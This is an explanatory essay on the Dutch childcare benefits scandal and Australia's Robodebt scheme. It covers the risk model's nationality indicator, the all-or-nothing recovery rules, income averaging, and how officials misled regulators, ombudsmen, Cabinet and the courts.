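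The tax authority said the indicator had been in use since 2013. The regulator could confirm this only from March 2016 onwards, because nobody had documented the model's earlier training. The indicator was removed in October 2018 because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors, and it might well have stayed if it had still done so.

Nationality is relevant to entitlement because foreign parents must be living in the Netherlands lawfully. But the indicator could not distinguish between a French mother who was registered with a Dutch municipality, and could claim, and one who was not registered and could not. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that the indicator was discriminatory. It pointed out that combining nationality with registration or a residence permit would have been more accurate, and that the tax authority had never done this.

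When the model selected a file, the parent's draft award was held for review. Payment could be late, and the parent usually got a letter asking for evidence. An official then assessed the documents and, if satisfied, released the money with any arrears. But the official could not see which indicators had produced the score. The tax authority itself said that the employee "does not know why the system selects a case".

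The Dutch data protection regulator held that Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers solely automated decisions, did not apply to the model's discriminatory selection of files, because a person assessed each file afterwards. It classified the routine awards, which were fairly harmless, as solely automated, but found them lawful because the software applied criteria fixed by law to each parent's own details.

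### Investigating an agency and all its clients

People, rather than an algorithm, started the investigations central to the scandal. In 2013 a criminal gang made headlines for bringing people from Bulgaria, registering them at Dutch addresses and claiming benefits in their names. That year the tax authority set up a team called CAF to catch "facilitators", people who organised fraud for others. For childcare benefit, the suspected facilitators were usually childminding agencies and nurseries.

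An investigation started with a tip, perhaps from the police or the municipal health service, that an agency's timesheets did not add up or that one childminder had too many children. Staff ran a database query on the parents involved, summarised the results in a "quick-scan" and met to choose the next step. There was no fixed policy for this choice, and an employee told the regulator that staff relied mainly on expertise and experience. The Dutch human rights institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) classes such fraud investigations as always manual in its *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2022).

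The queries covered each parent's nationalities, including any second one. The tax authority explained that a group from the same background could be a sign of organised abuse. Twice in 2014 it went much further and requested data on all recent applicants of one nationality. In one case, after a tip about false tax deductions involving 120 to 150 people and a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam, staff requested data on everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had recently applied for benefits, including 6,047 applicants for childcare benefit. They found no clear link between nationality and abuse. In the other case, staff requested data on all 363 recent Bulgarian applicants because of two suspicious citizen numbers, and decided to summon 246 of them by letter to a tax office counter.

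The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found no evidence that nationality had ever helped uncover organised fraud. It also read the minutes of the meetings where staff chose the next step, and saw no sign that nationality had affected their choices. The minutes offer only limited reassurance, because staff only began taking them in 2018, when the worst of the investigations were over.

The CAF 11 case, which eventually exposed the practice, concerned a childminding agency in Eindhoven. In 2014 the tax authority stopped the benefits of the agency's clients as a group, before establishing what any individual parent had done wrong. Officials assumed, as a rule of thumb, that about 80% of the parents in such cases were cheating.

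The model played a small part in this work. Investigators occasionally looked up the risk scores of parents connected with a tip to see whether many were high. According to the tax authority, investigators did not use the model to choose which agencies to investigate.

### The blacklist

A parent could also come under suspicion because of an entry in the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), a database of around 270,000 people in which staff across the tax authority recorded signs of possible fraud. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021) reported that FSV mainly supported the fight against fraud by administrative means rather than criminal prosecution. FSV did not score anyone, but it was dangerous because staff could mistake a colleague's unproven suspicion for an official fact.

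Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, in *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, use a study by the accountancy firm PwC to show how this happened. Several divisions could add and change entries, each by its own standards, and caseworkers had trouble finding out who had entered a suspicion or acted on it. People suspected of fraud or gross negligence were also put on a monitoring list, where they stayed for an average of 4.8 years. Risk models flagged any new signal about them for a personal check. More checks found more errors, and until 2019 the tax authority used data from the list to train and test the models. A model's risk assessment could therefore originate in one official's hunch.

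The same study found a misdescription inside the organisation. Caseworkers could tick a box called "1x1" to show that someone needed further assessment. Staff at the national debt collection centre had been told otherwise and believed a tick meant proven fraud, so they refused those people a personal payment plan.

### Why small errors became huge debts

The law, rather than any of this, explains why a parent could owe nearly €10,000 because of a missing €500. If the tax authority decided that it had overpaid someone, Article 26 of the general benefits act obliged it to recover the whole overpayment, with no power to reduce it, as the College voor de Rechten van de Mens explains. Parents also had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves, and officials took the strict view that those who could not prove they had paid their full share were entitled to nothing.

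Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year. The benefit covers 80%, or €9,600, which leaves €2,400 for the mother to pay. She can prove that she paid €1,900.

| | Proportionate rule | All-or-nothing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Costs that count | €11,500 | €0 |
| Benefit due at 80% | €9,200 | €0 |
| Benefit received | €9,600 | €9,600 |
| Debt | €400 | €9,600 |

The standard repayment plan lasted 24 months, so she would have to pay €400 a month. She could ask for a plan based on what she could afford, but the tax authority refused this to anyone it had labelled as acting with "intent or gross negligence".

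For years the Council of State, the highest administrative court for these cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule. In October 2019 it changed its interpretation and allowed proportionate recovery. Parliament had not yet amended the law, so the law had always allowed a less strict reading.

### What parents and judges were told

Parents typically learned that something was wrong when their payments stopped or they received a letter demanding contracts, invoices and bank statements. Many sent everything they had and then received another demand. When they asked what was missing or incorrect, they often got no answer, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

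There were two reasons for this silence. If the model had selected the file, the official handling it did not know why and could not have explained it to the parent. In the group investigations, staff knew that they suspected the agency but did not tell the parents. A mother who thought the problem was her paperwork could spend months looking for receipts when she needed to challenge the suspicion about the agency.

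When parents obtained their own files at the end of 2019, many of the pages were almost entirely blacked out.

The tax authority also left documents out of the files it gave judges in the Eindhoven appeals, although an authority must give an administrative court all the documents relevant to a case. A judge who had only the parent's paperwork would see an ordinary dispute about whether the parent could prove her costs. The missing documents would have given the judge reason to ask why the authority had stopped everyone's benefits at once.

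The courts were partly responsible, even though their files were incomplete. Judges could see from the papers they had that parents were losing a year's benefit over small shortfalls, and for years most of them accepted it. In 2021 the district courts and the Council of State acknowledged that they had failed to protect parents well enough.

### What the regulator was told

In 2016 the Eindhoven agency discovered that the tax authority was keeping parents' second nationality in an Excel file, according to the Dutch tax news service Nextens. A nursery in Almere complained that half its parents had lost their benefit, and that nearly all of those who lost it were of foreign origin. In April and July 2017 the regulator received reports about the use of nationality, and asked the tax authority about them.

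The tax authority replied in July 2017 that it held no data on the second nationality of Dutch applicants, and that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. Neither statement was true. In May 2018 the authority's benefits system still recorded two nationalities for 1.4 million people, and the model was using Dutch nationality as an indicator. When the regulator's inspectors visited in April 2019, the director of the benefits division admitted that the first statement was "not correct", but called the second only "not entirely complete".

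The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found the first falsehood by reading the tax authority's correspondence with the National Ombudsman, who was investigating in 2018 how the tax authority chose applications to check. The tax authority had told the Ombudsman that second nationalities collected before 2014 were still in its system, which contradicted what it had told the regulator.

In that correspondence, the tax authority also assured the Ombudsman that a second nationality or a migration background was not a decision rule "and therefore no reason for selection". This was correct about second nationality but very misleading, because until October that year the model gave higher scores to people without Dutch nationality. Anyone who wanted to know whether foreigners faced more checks would have concluded that they did not.

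Some evidence was no longer available when the regulator asked for it. In 2013 the benefits division had requested monthly counts of applications by nationality. The employee responsible said that he had deleted all these queries to comply with the GDPR, and only one result was found, in an employee's own files. The regulator therefore could not establish how long the counts had continued or what anyone had done with them. On 23 June 2020, about three weeks before the regulator finished its report, the tax authority disclosed another query that included nationality, run weekly. The regulator published its report without investigating this query, to avoid further delay.

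Aleid Wolfsen, the regulator's chair, said at the report's launch that the tax authority had misled his staff several times and that "the truth was not always told immediately", according to Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*. The report shows that the statements were false, but not who knew this when the letter of July 2017 went out. Staff who worked with the scorecards could have corrected the letter, because the scorecards had nationality printed on them.

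### The Palmen memo and Parliament

Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer in the tax authority's benefits division, wrote a memo about the Eindhoven case in March 2017, shortly after the Council of State had ruled against the authority in it. She advised that the authority had acted reprehensibly and should compensate the parents, but managers did not follow her advice. That August the National Ombudsman severely criticised the treatment of 232 families in the same case in a report that also called for compensation, but the authority continued to fight the case.

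Parliament did not receive the memo until October 2020. By then, MPs had questioned ministers about the affair for more than three years without knowing that Palmen, the authority's own lawyer, had agreed with the parents. The omission had large consequences, because a minister could present the affair as a legal dispute even though an internal expert had already called it wrongdoing. Palmen later became the state secretary responsible for compensating the victims.

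MPs learned in stages how the tax authority had used nationality. In June 2019, weeks after journalists at RTL Nieuws and Trouw had written about the practice, the state secretary for finance told MPs that the benefits division had recently decided to leave nationality out of its queries. In May 2020 his successor told them that other parts of the tax authority had also used nationality in risk models and selection rules.

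A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath in November 2020. Its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed the tax authority and ministers, but also Parliament for passing such a harsh law and the administrative courts for upholding a strict reading of it. It also harshly criticised ministers and officials for how poorly they had informed MPs. The government resigned a month after the report.

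A fuller parliamentary inquiry examined three decades of Dutch anti-fraud policy. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), its February 2024 report, found that government, Parliament and the courts had all failed the people affected, and warned that this could happen again. Both inquiries treated the use of data as part of a wider failure, and neither presented the model as the main cause.

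In November 2021 the regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the minister of finance €2.75 million for keeping the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, using a nationality indicator in the model, and using nationality in fraud investigations. The minister accepted the findings. In April 2022 the regulator added a €3.7 million fine over FSV. Both fines were for the unlawful use of personal data, not for the false answers the tax authority gave the regulator about it.

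### A court that refused to take the state's word

A Dutch court was stricter about secrecy in a case about another system, SyRI, which combined data from several public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Civil rights groups sued the state, which denied that SyRI used deep learning but would not show the court the risk model or its indicators, on the grounds that people could use them to avoid detection. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that it could not verify the state's description without this information. It ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life because it did not make the system transparent and verifiable enough. The state's failure to produce the information counted against it, just as parents in the childcare cases usually lost if they could not produce a document.

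### How far was this an algorithm scandal?

Amnesty International makes the strongest case that the model played a major part in the scandal. It argues that the use of nationality amounted to racial profiling, that the tax authority suspended the benefits of parents whom the model selected, and that neither officials nor parents could explain or contest a score because the model was a self-learning "black box". Amnesty also says the authority had to recover enough money from supposed fraudsters to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it an incentive to treat doubtful cases as fraud.

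The regulator agreed that the model discriminated by nationality, but did not find enough evidence of racial discrimination. It saw no sign that the authority had meant to distinguish by race or ethnic origin, or could have foreseen that effect. Amnesty infers from the choice of indicator that the designers associated foreigners with fraud. That inference is plausible because the indicator came from officials' earlier impressions, but the choice is not direct evidence of what the designers believed.

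The College voor de Rechten van de Mens examined effects rather than motive. It analysed the tax authority's data for 2014 and 2018 to see whether parents of foreign origin were more likely to face anti-fraud measures. Nextens reported that they were eight times as likely to be suspected of fraud. The authority must now prove in each individual complaint that it did not discriminate. The finding is strong evidence of unequal treatment but much weaker evidence about the model, because the institute studied the model together with other checks, the blacklist and the "intent or gross negligence" label.

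No public body appears to have published a count of victims by how they were selected, but the model's share can be roughly estimated from the number of applications it sent to officials. At 100 a month from the start of 2013 to the end of 2019, it would have sent 8,400. Even if each came from a different parent and every parent was a victim, they would account for just under a third of Bouwmeester's 26,000. The real share was probably much smaller, since some of the selected applications must have contained errors and officials approved others. The estimate assumes that the monthly figure stayed at 100, and it leaves out the model's indirect influence through the scores that investigators looked up.

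The model was only one of several ways of selecting files. Rule-based checks picked out files with, for example, very high awards or two claims for the same child. The same law applied to parents whether the model or a rule-based check had selected them.

The Eindhoven investigation would have gone ahead without the model, because it started with a tip and officials decided to stop the payments. If the recovery rule had been proportionate, the mother who was €500 short would have owed €400, even with the model in use. She might still have suffered discrimination, which is wrong even when it leads to no debt, but she would not have lost her home.

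Bouwmeester's own article shows how easily the two explanations can be confused. It describes the anti-fraud policy as "based on a risk-detection algorithm", but mainly argues that weak control by Parliament and the courts allowed the scandal to begin and last so long. The second explanation fits the evidence better. Amnesty does not really dispute this. It says it does not attribute all the harm to discrimination, and calls the model "a small but important and underreported aspect" of the scandal.

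The distinction affects which remedies would help. Amnesty wants a ban on self-learning algorithms in government decisions with legal effects, and a public register of algorithms, which the Netherlands has since opened. Either measure might have exposed or removed the nationality indicator sooner, but the parents in Eindhoven would still not have learned why their money had stopped, because the answer was in an investigator's file.

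## Robodebt: what Cabinet, the Ombudsman, tribunals and welfare recipients were told

Australian welfare recipients also received unexplained debts, but the cause was simpler than in the Dutch cases. From 2015 to 2019 the government assumed that people had earned the same amount in every fortnight of a year, and demanded money back from many whose earnings had varied. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. According to the report *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the method did not produce accurate results or comply with the law on calculating income.

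The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its agency Centrelink, designed and ran the scheme. The Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits policy and legislation. Some of the most damaging false statements passed between officials of the two departments before reaching anyone else.

### From a tax record to a debt

According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Human Services obtained each person's earnings for a financial year from the tax office, which had received them from employers. Software compared the total with what the person had declared to Centrelink. If the two differed, the department wrote to the person, telling them to confirm or correct the employer's figure online.

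If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference, or agreed with the employer's figure, the software applied income averaging, dividing the total evenly over the period the employer had reported, often the whole year (26 fortnights). If the fortnightly average was more than the person could earn on a full benefit, the software treated the benefit as overpaid and raised a debt. The department could add a 10% penalty. It took the money from people's current benefits or tax refunds, or passed the debt to collectors.

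All of this was arithmetic by fixed rules, with no AI. The weakness lay in the assumption that earnings were steady.

Australian law bases benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight, so that someone who has no work in March gets help in March. Suppose Leah earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of a year, then loses her job and spends the other 13 on benefits, correctly declaring no earnings.

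| | What Leah earned | What averaging assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 13 fortnights in work | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Each of 13 fortnights on benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| Total for the year | $26,000 | $26,000 |
| Total while on benefit | $0 | $13,000 |

Averaging has created $13,000 of fictitious undeclared income. To simplify the benefit rules, suppose Leah received $500 a fortnight in benefits and that anyone earning $1,000 a fortnight was entitled to nothing. Her calculated debt would be 13 × $500, or $6,500, and the penalty would raise it to $7,150.

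If Leah's employer had reported the exact dates of her job, the software would have put the $26,000 in the right fortnights and found no debt. But employers did not have to report dates more precise than the financial year. Exact dates would also have been little help to a casual worker whose shifts changed every week. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who gave the Royal Commission an expert report, pointed out on Austaxpolicy that averaging works particularly badly for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

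Human Services had evidence of this problem before the scheme began. In 2014 its staff compared debts calculated by averaging with debts officers had worked out manually, and just over 95% differed. That figure comes from a summary of the Royal Commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. It does not show how large the differences were, but nobody should have described the results as accurate after that comparison.

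### Which human checks went, and which came back

Human Services had matched tax data for years, but before 2015 a mismatch only started an investigation. Each year officers chose the 20,000 or so files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They read each file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. They seldom used averaging, and then usually only when the person agreed that it matched their real income.

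| Period | What staff did | What happened if the person did not reply |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2015 | Investigated each selected case and questioned employers | The officer looked for other evidence |
| 2015 to 2016 | Ran pilots and a manual programme while engineers built the online system | Staff applied averaging by hand |
| From September 2016 | Dealt with exceptions and told callers to go online | Software applied averaging |
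| From February 2017 | Answered calls and carried out a manual step before any averaging | The department suspended averaging until August, then resumed it |

Staff handled the cases in the 2015 pilots, but the debts were no more accurate, because staff averaged annual income across fortnights, as the software later did. About 60% of the welfare recipients in the pilots did not respond, far more than Human Services had assumed, so averaging was going to be the normal outcome.

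The online system worked so badly that the department had to take on large numbers of temporary staff to handle enquiries. Even after the manual step returned, the department used averaging to calculate between 52% and 66% of debts in the three financial years from mid-2017. A person now looked at a case before the debt went out, but was not expected to get pay records from the employer. The old investigations had worked because officers collected evidence of what someone had earned in each fortnight, and neither the software nor the new staff did that.

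### What Cabinet read in March 2015

The idea came from the compliance branch at Human Services, where managers wanted many more reviews. The two officials most responsible for it were not lawyers. A branch paper of June 2014 stated that legislation did not prevent averaging, but the section of the Social Security Act it cited allowed averaging only in particular circumstances.

Social Services asked its lawyers, who advised late in 2014 that a debt calculated this way "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". A policy adviser added that the amount might be wrong.

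In January 2015 Social Services sent its objections to Mark Withnell, the general manager at Human Services whose division was developing the proposal. He passed them to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". The brief that went to ministers on 12 February still said that the law would have to change, but it did not make clear that averaging was the reason. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, signed it on 20 February, agreeing that the departments should develop the proposal and work on the legislation it needed.

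On 26 February Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, told her counterpart at Human Services, Malisa Golightly, that Human Services could not change how it calculated income unless Parliament changed the law. Wilson called this her department's bottom line. The next day Withnell met two of Wilson's officials and told them that a revised proposal would not involve averaging. He then had a colleague delete the references to averaging from the draft and add a sentence promising that the method of assessing income would stay the same. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report by Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, found that these changes were cosmetic and that averaging remained the essence of the scheme.

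The Expenditure Review Committee, the Cabinet committee that approves spending, accepted the proposal on 25 March. Its members read that the way officials assessed income would not change and that the measure needed no legislation, but they read nothing about averaging or the 2014 legal advice.

The numbers in the proposal were a clue that little had changed. It still projected 866,857 reviews over three years, or nearly 290,000 a year, and savings of $1.1 billion, compared with $1.2 billion in the February brief. Human Services could investigate fewer than 30,000 cases a year by hand. Without averaging, it would have needed about ten times as many investigators, which nobody had budgeted for. A minister who did not know the department's existing capacity would have had trouble noticing that clue.

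The omission also let the government avoid a debate in Parliament. To make averaging lawful, ministers would have needed a bill that retrospectively changed the rules for people who had received benefits years before. The Royal Commission thought such a bill would certainly have met opposition.

### What the letters left out

The first letter gave people a figure for their earnings and asked them to check it. It did not warn them that Human Services would spread the figure evenly over the year if they confirmed it. Leah could log on, see her employer's name and the $26,000 figure, and truthfully click to agree, which would produce her $7,150 debt.

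The letters' wording also made a reply sound compulsory ("You need to tell us"), although the department was not using any of its legal powers to demand information. Staff who had taken advice on "behavioural insights" left out the compliance division's telephone number to push people online. Many letters never arrived, because the department used the last address it had for people who had left the benefit system years earlier. Some of these people first heard of their debt from a debt collector. Felicity de Somerville of Melbourne told Michael West Media that Centrelink had taken $11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017 (*‘Grossly disappointing’*, 2026).

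People who wanted to contest a debt had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, but Centrelink's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business, and others would not help.

The debt notice did not explain the calculation either. Someone in Leah's position could see that the department was claiming a debt, but not that it had moved half her wages into the months when she was unemployed. She would look for a mistake in her own declarations, which were correct. By 27 January 2017 Human Services had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

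### "No change": the public defence of 2017

By then the scheme was a national controversy. Human Services had increased its letters to 20,000 a week in September 2016, and over Christmas newspapers published many accounts of people who could show that their debts were wrong. In December the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the human services minister, Alan Tudge, explaining that averaging was producing inaccurate debts.

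The department's main answer to critics was that it was assessing income and calculating debts as it always had. Kathryn Campbell, its secretary (the most senior official), told staff this on 25 January 2017, and press officers and ministers repeated it. The Royal Commission found the claim false, and irrelevant to the criticisms.

Officials described averaging as a "last resort", and some of them believed it. They reasoned that before 2015 officers had sometimes averaged a person's income after trying everything else, and that the department now did so only when the person had failed to provide anything better. But the earlier officers had read the file and questioned the employer first, whereas the department now averaged after a letter went unanswered, perhaps one sent to an old address. A listener who heard "last resort" would assume that someone had investigated first.

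The argument also fails in law. Annette Musolino, the department's chief lawyer, later told a new secretary that officials could rely on the best evidence available to them. The Royal Commission answered that the evidence must be able to support the decision. If the department knows only that Leah earned $26,000 in a year, it does not know what she earned in the second week of March, even if the annual figure is the best evidence available.

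Human Services and its critics also disagreed about the error rate. The department revealed that about 80% of its first letters had led to a debt, and critics called the other 20% errors. The department objected that it was only asking people to explain a discrepancy, so a person who did so was not the victim of a mistake. That was a reasonable point about the letters, but it drew attention to the 20% of people who owed nothing, when the larger problem was among the 80% who now had debts, most of which were apparently based on averaging.

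Tudge ordered improvements, including the manual step before averaging. The Royal Commission accepted that he partly wanted the system to work better, but found that he also wanted to repair its image and avoid scrutiny of its fundamental features. He left in place both averaging and the requirement that people prove they owed nothing. His office also gave the media information about individual recipients who had complained, which the commission called an abuse of his power. By July 2017 he knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families believed the scheme had contributed.

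Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, also warned colleagues and managers from early 2016 that the process did not gather the information needed to investigate a discrepancy properly. She wrote to Campbell in January 2017, and the Royal Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with her concerns.

A Senate committee investigated the scheme in 2017 and criticised it, but ministers could cite a report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman in response. Parliamentary privilege limits how a royal commission can use evidence given to Parliament, so the Royal Commission's findings deal mainly with what officials and ministers said elsewhere.

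Ministers were still defending the debts as accurate in 2019. Stuart Robert, who became the responsible minister that year, cited accuracy figures "which he knew could not be right", according to the Royal Commission, as quoted by the Goulburn Post. He argued that ministers have to defend the government's programmes in public. The commission replied that this duty did not require anyone to make false statements of fact. Robert told the Canberra Times that he had worked hard to get the legal advice and close the scheme.

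### What the Ombudsman asked for and what he got

The Ombudsman opened an investigation in January 2017 and asked, among other things, whether the scheme was lawful. Social Services had the 2014 advice, which suggested that it was not. Officials met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January. Two days later, the department asked one of the lawyers who had written that advice for another opinion. She now wrote that Human Services could act on averaged income as a last resort if the person had been given a chance to reply. She cited no legislation or case. The Royal Commission found that a colleague had put pressure on her.

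On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked for any legal advice that Social Services had received on averaging. An official drafted a reply on 23 February that enclosed both opinions. Someone removed the 2014 advice within five and a half hours, and the department sent only the favourable opinion. Wilson approved the reply with the words "Fine to go". She later conceded to the NACC that she had probably made or ordered the change, but denied intending to mislead anyone.

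The omission came to light quickly because Human Services had separately given the Ombudsman the brief that Morrison had signed in 2015, which stated that Social Services believed the law would have to change. The Ombudsman's office wrote again on 24 February to ask for the advice behind that statement.

Social Services sent the 2014 opinion on 1 March, with an explanation of why it no longer applied. It said that Human Services had responded to the concerns by changing its process so that people could correct the tax office's figures, and that Social Services had then realised no legislation was needed. But a draft of the proposal from 9 January 2015 gave people that opportunity well before the supposed change. A chance to reply also does not resolve the lawyers' objection that an annual average is not a fortnightly income.

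The NACC heard some evidence that the earliest version of the idea, in 2014, would have raised debts without contacting anyone, so the claim that Human Services had at some point adjusted the process might have been true on its own. It was still false in context, because it presented the adjustment as the reason Social Services changed its mind in early 2015.

The Ombudsman's staff understood how the scheme worked. An appendix to their draft report of March 2017 accurately described the averaging process and concluded that legislation did not authorise it. The published version omitted the appendix, and the NACC could not explain why.

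The report published in April instead found that the scheme's business rules "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements". Human Services staff had contributed a good deal to the text. The report included a letter from the secretary of Social Services, Finn Pratt, giving an assurance that the system was operating in line with the legislation. Pratt did not know about the 2014 advice and had not asked whether there was any. For the next two years ministers and officials used the Ombudsman's report to answer anyone who questioned the scheme's legality.

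The departments' lack of candour seriously hindered the investigation but was probably not the only reason it failed. By the time the draft was written, the Ombudsman had the adverse advice and a sound analysis from his own staff, but he chose not to raise the legal question in public.

Much the same happened in 2019, when the Ombudsman's office was preparing a follow-up report with a section on legality. Renée Leon, by then secretary of Human Services, wrote to the Ombudsman on 8 March that the legal position was "not uncertain". She asked him to remove the section, partly because a court case was pending, and he agreed. On 27 March Leon received advice from government lawyers that contradicted this statement. The Ombudsman sent her an advance copy of his final report two days later, but she did not correct what she had told him. The Royal Commission found that her original statement was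 misleading and had no proper basis.

### The consultants' unfinished report

In early 2017 Human Services hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to examine how the scheme operated. PwC had almost completed a critical report by June. The department paid the full contract price but never took delivery of the report.

The Royal Commission concluded that Campbell had decided PwC should not finish its report, because she thought the detailed criticisms in it would damage the department and herself. The NACC demanded PwC's records in 2025 and received eight documents, none of which recorded an instruction or a decision to stop work. The NACC found that Campbell had not engaged in corrupt conduct. She could have given an instruction orally, but without a written one the allegation rests mostly on inference from the odd fact that the department paid for a report and did not ask PwC to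 hand it over.

Whoever made the decision, an unfinished report lets an agency that wants to avoid scrutiny hear the findings in a meeting without having a final document to disclose. A similar thing happened in August 2018, when the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful. Social Services paid the bill but never asked for a final version, and it did nothing with the draft while Human Services went on raising debts for more than a year.

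### Rulings that nobody could read

People who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. Few did, because they first had to work out how the department had calculated the debt, but some of those who appealed won on the central point. On 8 March 2017, a week after Social Services assured the Ombudsman's office that no legislation was needed, a tribunal member ruled that averaging alone was not enough evidence of a debt.

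Human Services could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier if it thought such rulings were wrong, but a binding loss would have threatened the whole scheme, and second-tier decisions attracted more attention. The department chose instead to obey each ruling only in the individual case. It recalculated that person's debt from other evidence and kept averaging everyone else's income.

It could do this because the tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions in social security cases, so a person who appealed had no way to find out that someone with the same problem had already won. The department's appeals manager, however, compiled summaries of the cases and sent them to Musolino in April and May 2017. The law required officials to pay due regard to relevant rulings, and the department's own arrangements required it to refer significant ones to Social Services, but it did not refer one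 until mid-2018. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends making first-tier decisions with significant legal conclusions easy for the public to find.

Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, made the reasoning public in a 2018 article, which argued that the debts had no legal proof behind them. Peter Hanks, a leading barrister, had made similar criticisms at a conference in July 2017. A Human Services lawyer there emailed Musolino a summary as he spoke, and Musolino sent a version to Campbell that evening, but the department did not seek outside advice.

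### Masterton, Amato and the class action

In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton asked the Federal Court to review her debt, and within days Human Services recalculated it. Government lawyers advised in March that she had good prospects of winning, because her income had varied and no law allowed the department to treat it as constant. The department used other evidence to reduce her debt to zero, hoping to end the case, rather than concede that averaging was unlawful or argue the point before a judge.

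Deanna Amato brought a second case in June. The department had meanwhile asked the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser on such questions, for an opinion, after taking five months to prepare and send the request. The opinion, which arrived on 24 September 2019, was that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady amount over exactly the period in question. Robert received it on 29 October. On 19 November he announced that the department would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income.

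The government then conceded Amato's case before there was a contested hearing, although the Federal Court is often described as having struck the scheme down. With the government's agreement, the court declared that averaged tax data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. The same reasoning applied to everyone whose debt rested only on averaging, so the concession settled the matter for them too.

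A class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, began on the day of Robert's announcement. The Solicitor-General advised in May 2020 that the government was bound to lose the claim for repayment, and the government announced the refunds soon afterwards. It settled the action in November, on the morning the trial was due to begin. The New Daily (2023) put the settlement at $1.2 billion, which includes refunds, cancelled debts and compensation.

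The litigation succeeded where the Ombudsman and the tribunal had failed, although the tribunal and the Ombudsman's staff had both reached the correct legal conclusion in March 2017. Human Services could comply quietly with a tribunal ruling, and it could persuade the Ombudsman to leave a section out of its report. But in the Federal Court it faced a public ruling that would apply to the whole scheme, and it had to present a legal defence after its own lawyers had told it that it had none.

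### What two inquiries concluded about individuals

A new government set up the Royal Commission in August 2022, under the former judge Catherine Holmes. Her July 2023 report found "dishonesty and collusion" to conceal the scheme's lack of legal foundation. In a sealed chapter, she referred six people to the federal National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC).

The NACC at first declined to act. Its inspector found that its commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest over one of the six people referred to it. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, then took a fresh look at the referrals and recommended an investigation. Deputy Commissioner Kylie Kilgour led it, according to the response from the ministers responsible, Gallagher, Rowland and Plibersek. She took evidence in private from more than 40 witnesses. Her report, published on 11 March 2026, publicly named the six for the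 first time, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*.

| Person and role at the time | What the Royal Commission alleged | What the NACC found |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, general manager, Human Services | Deliberately misled Cabinet | Corrupt conduct, for misleading Social Services |
| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | Corrupt conduct, for misleading the Ombudsman |
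| Catherine Halbert, senior official, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, chief counsel, Human Services | Dishonestly withheld legal advice, then overstated the legal case | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, secretary, Human Services | Took part in misleading Cabinet, stopped a request for legal advice and stopped the PwC report | No corrupt conduct |
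| Scott Morrison, minister for social services | May have known that the proposal would mislead Cabinet, or dishonestly failed to ask | No corrupt conduct |

The NACC had to be "reasonably satisfied" on the balance of probabilities that corrupt conduct had occurred, meaning that it was more likely than not. This is a lower standard than criminal proof, but the NACC also followed *Briginshaw v Briginshaw*, a 1938 Australian High Court case under which a serious allegation needs stronger evidence. A finding of "no corrupt conduct" therefore means only that the evidence did not meet this test for a particular kind of dishonesty, and the person may still have made inaccurate statements or done their job badly.

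Both inquiries agreed that Withnell knew averaging was central to the scheme, but they disagreed about whom he meant to deceive. The Royal Commission inferred that he had deliberately misled Cabinet, because he knew about the legal advice and helped to write the proposal that omitted it. The NACC thought it "at least reasonably possible" that by late February 2015 his colleagues had persuaded him that the scheme needed no new law. If so, he did not intend to mislead Cabinet about whether it needed one.

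This reasoning is open to question. A reasonable possibility of innocence defeats a criminal charge, but the NACC was supposed to decide what was more likely. A belief that averaging was lawful also would not explain why he removed it from the proposal. He had told Social Services that averaging was gone, knowing that it was not, and the altered text then went to Cabinet. On the other hand, the NACC had heard him give evidence over two days, found much of it untruthful, and still was not satisfied that he intended to deceive ministers.

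It attributed his conduct mainly to exhaustion and to fear of Golightly, whom witnesses described as a bully who demanded results. She had died before either inquiry began, so she could not respond. The NACC rejected the argument that her instructions would have excused him.

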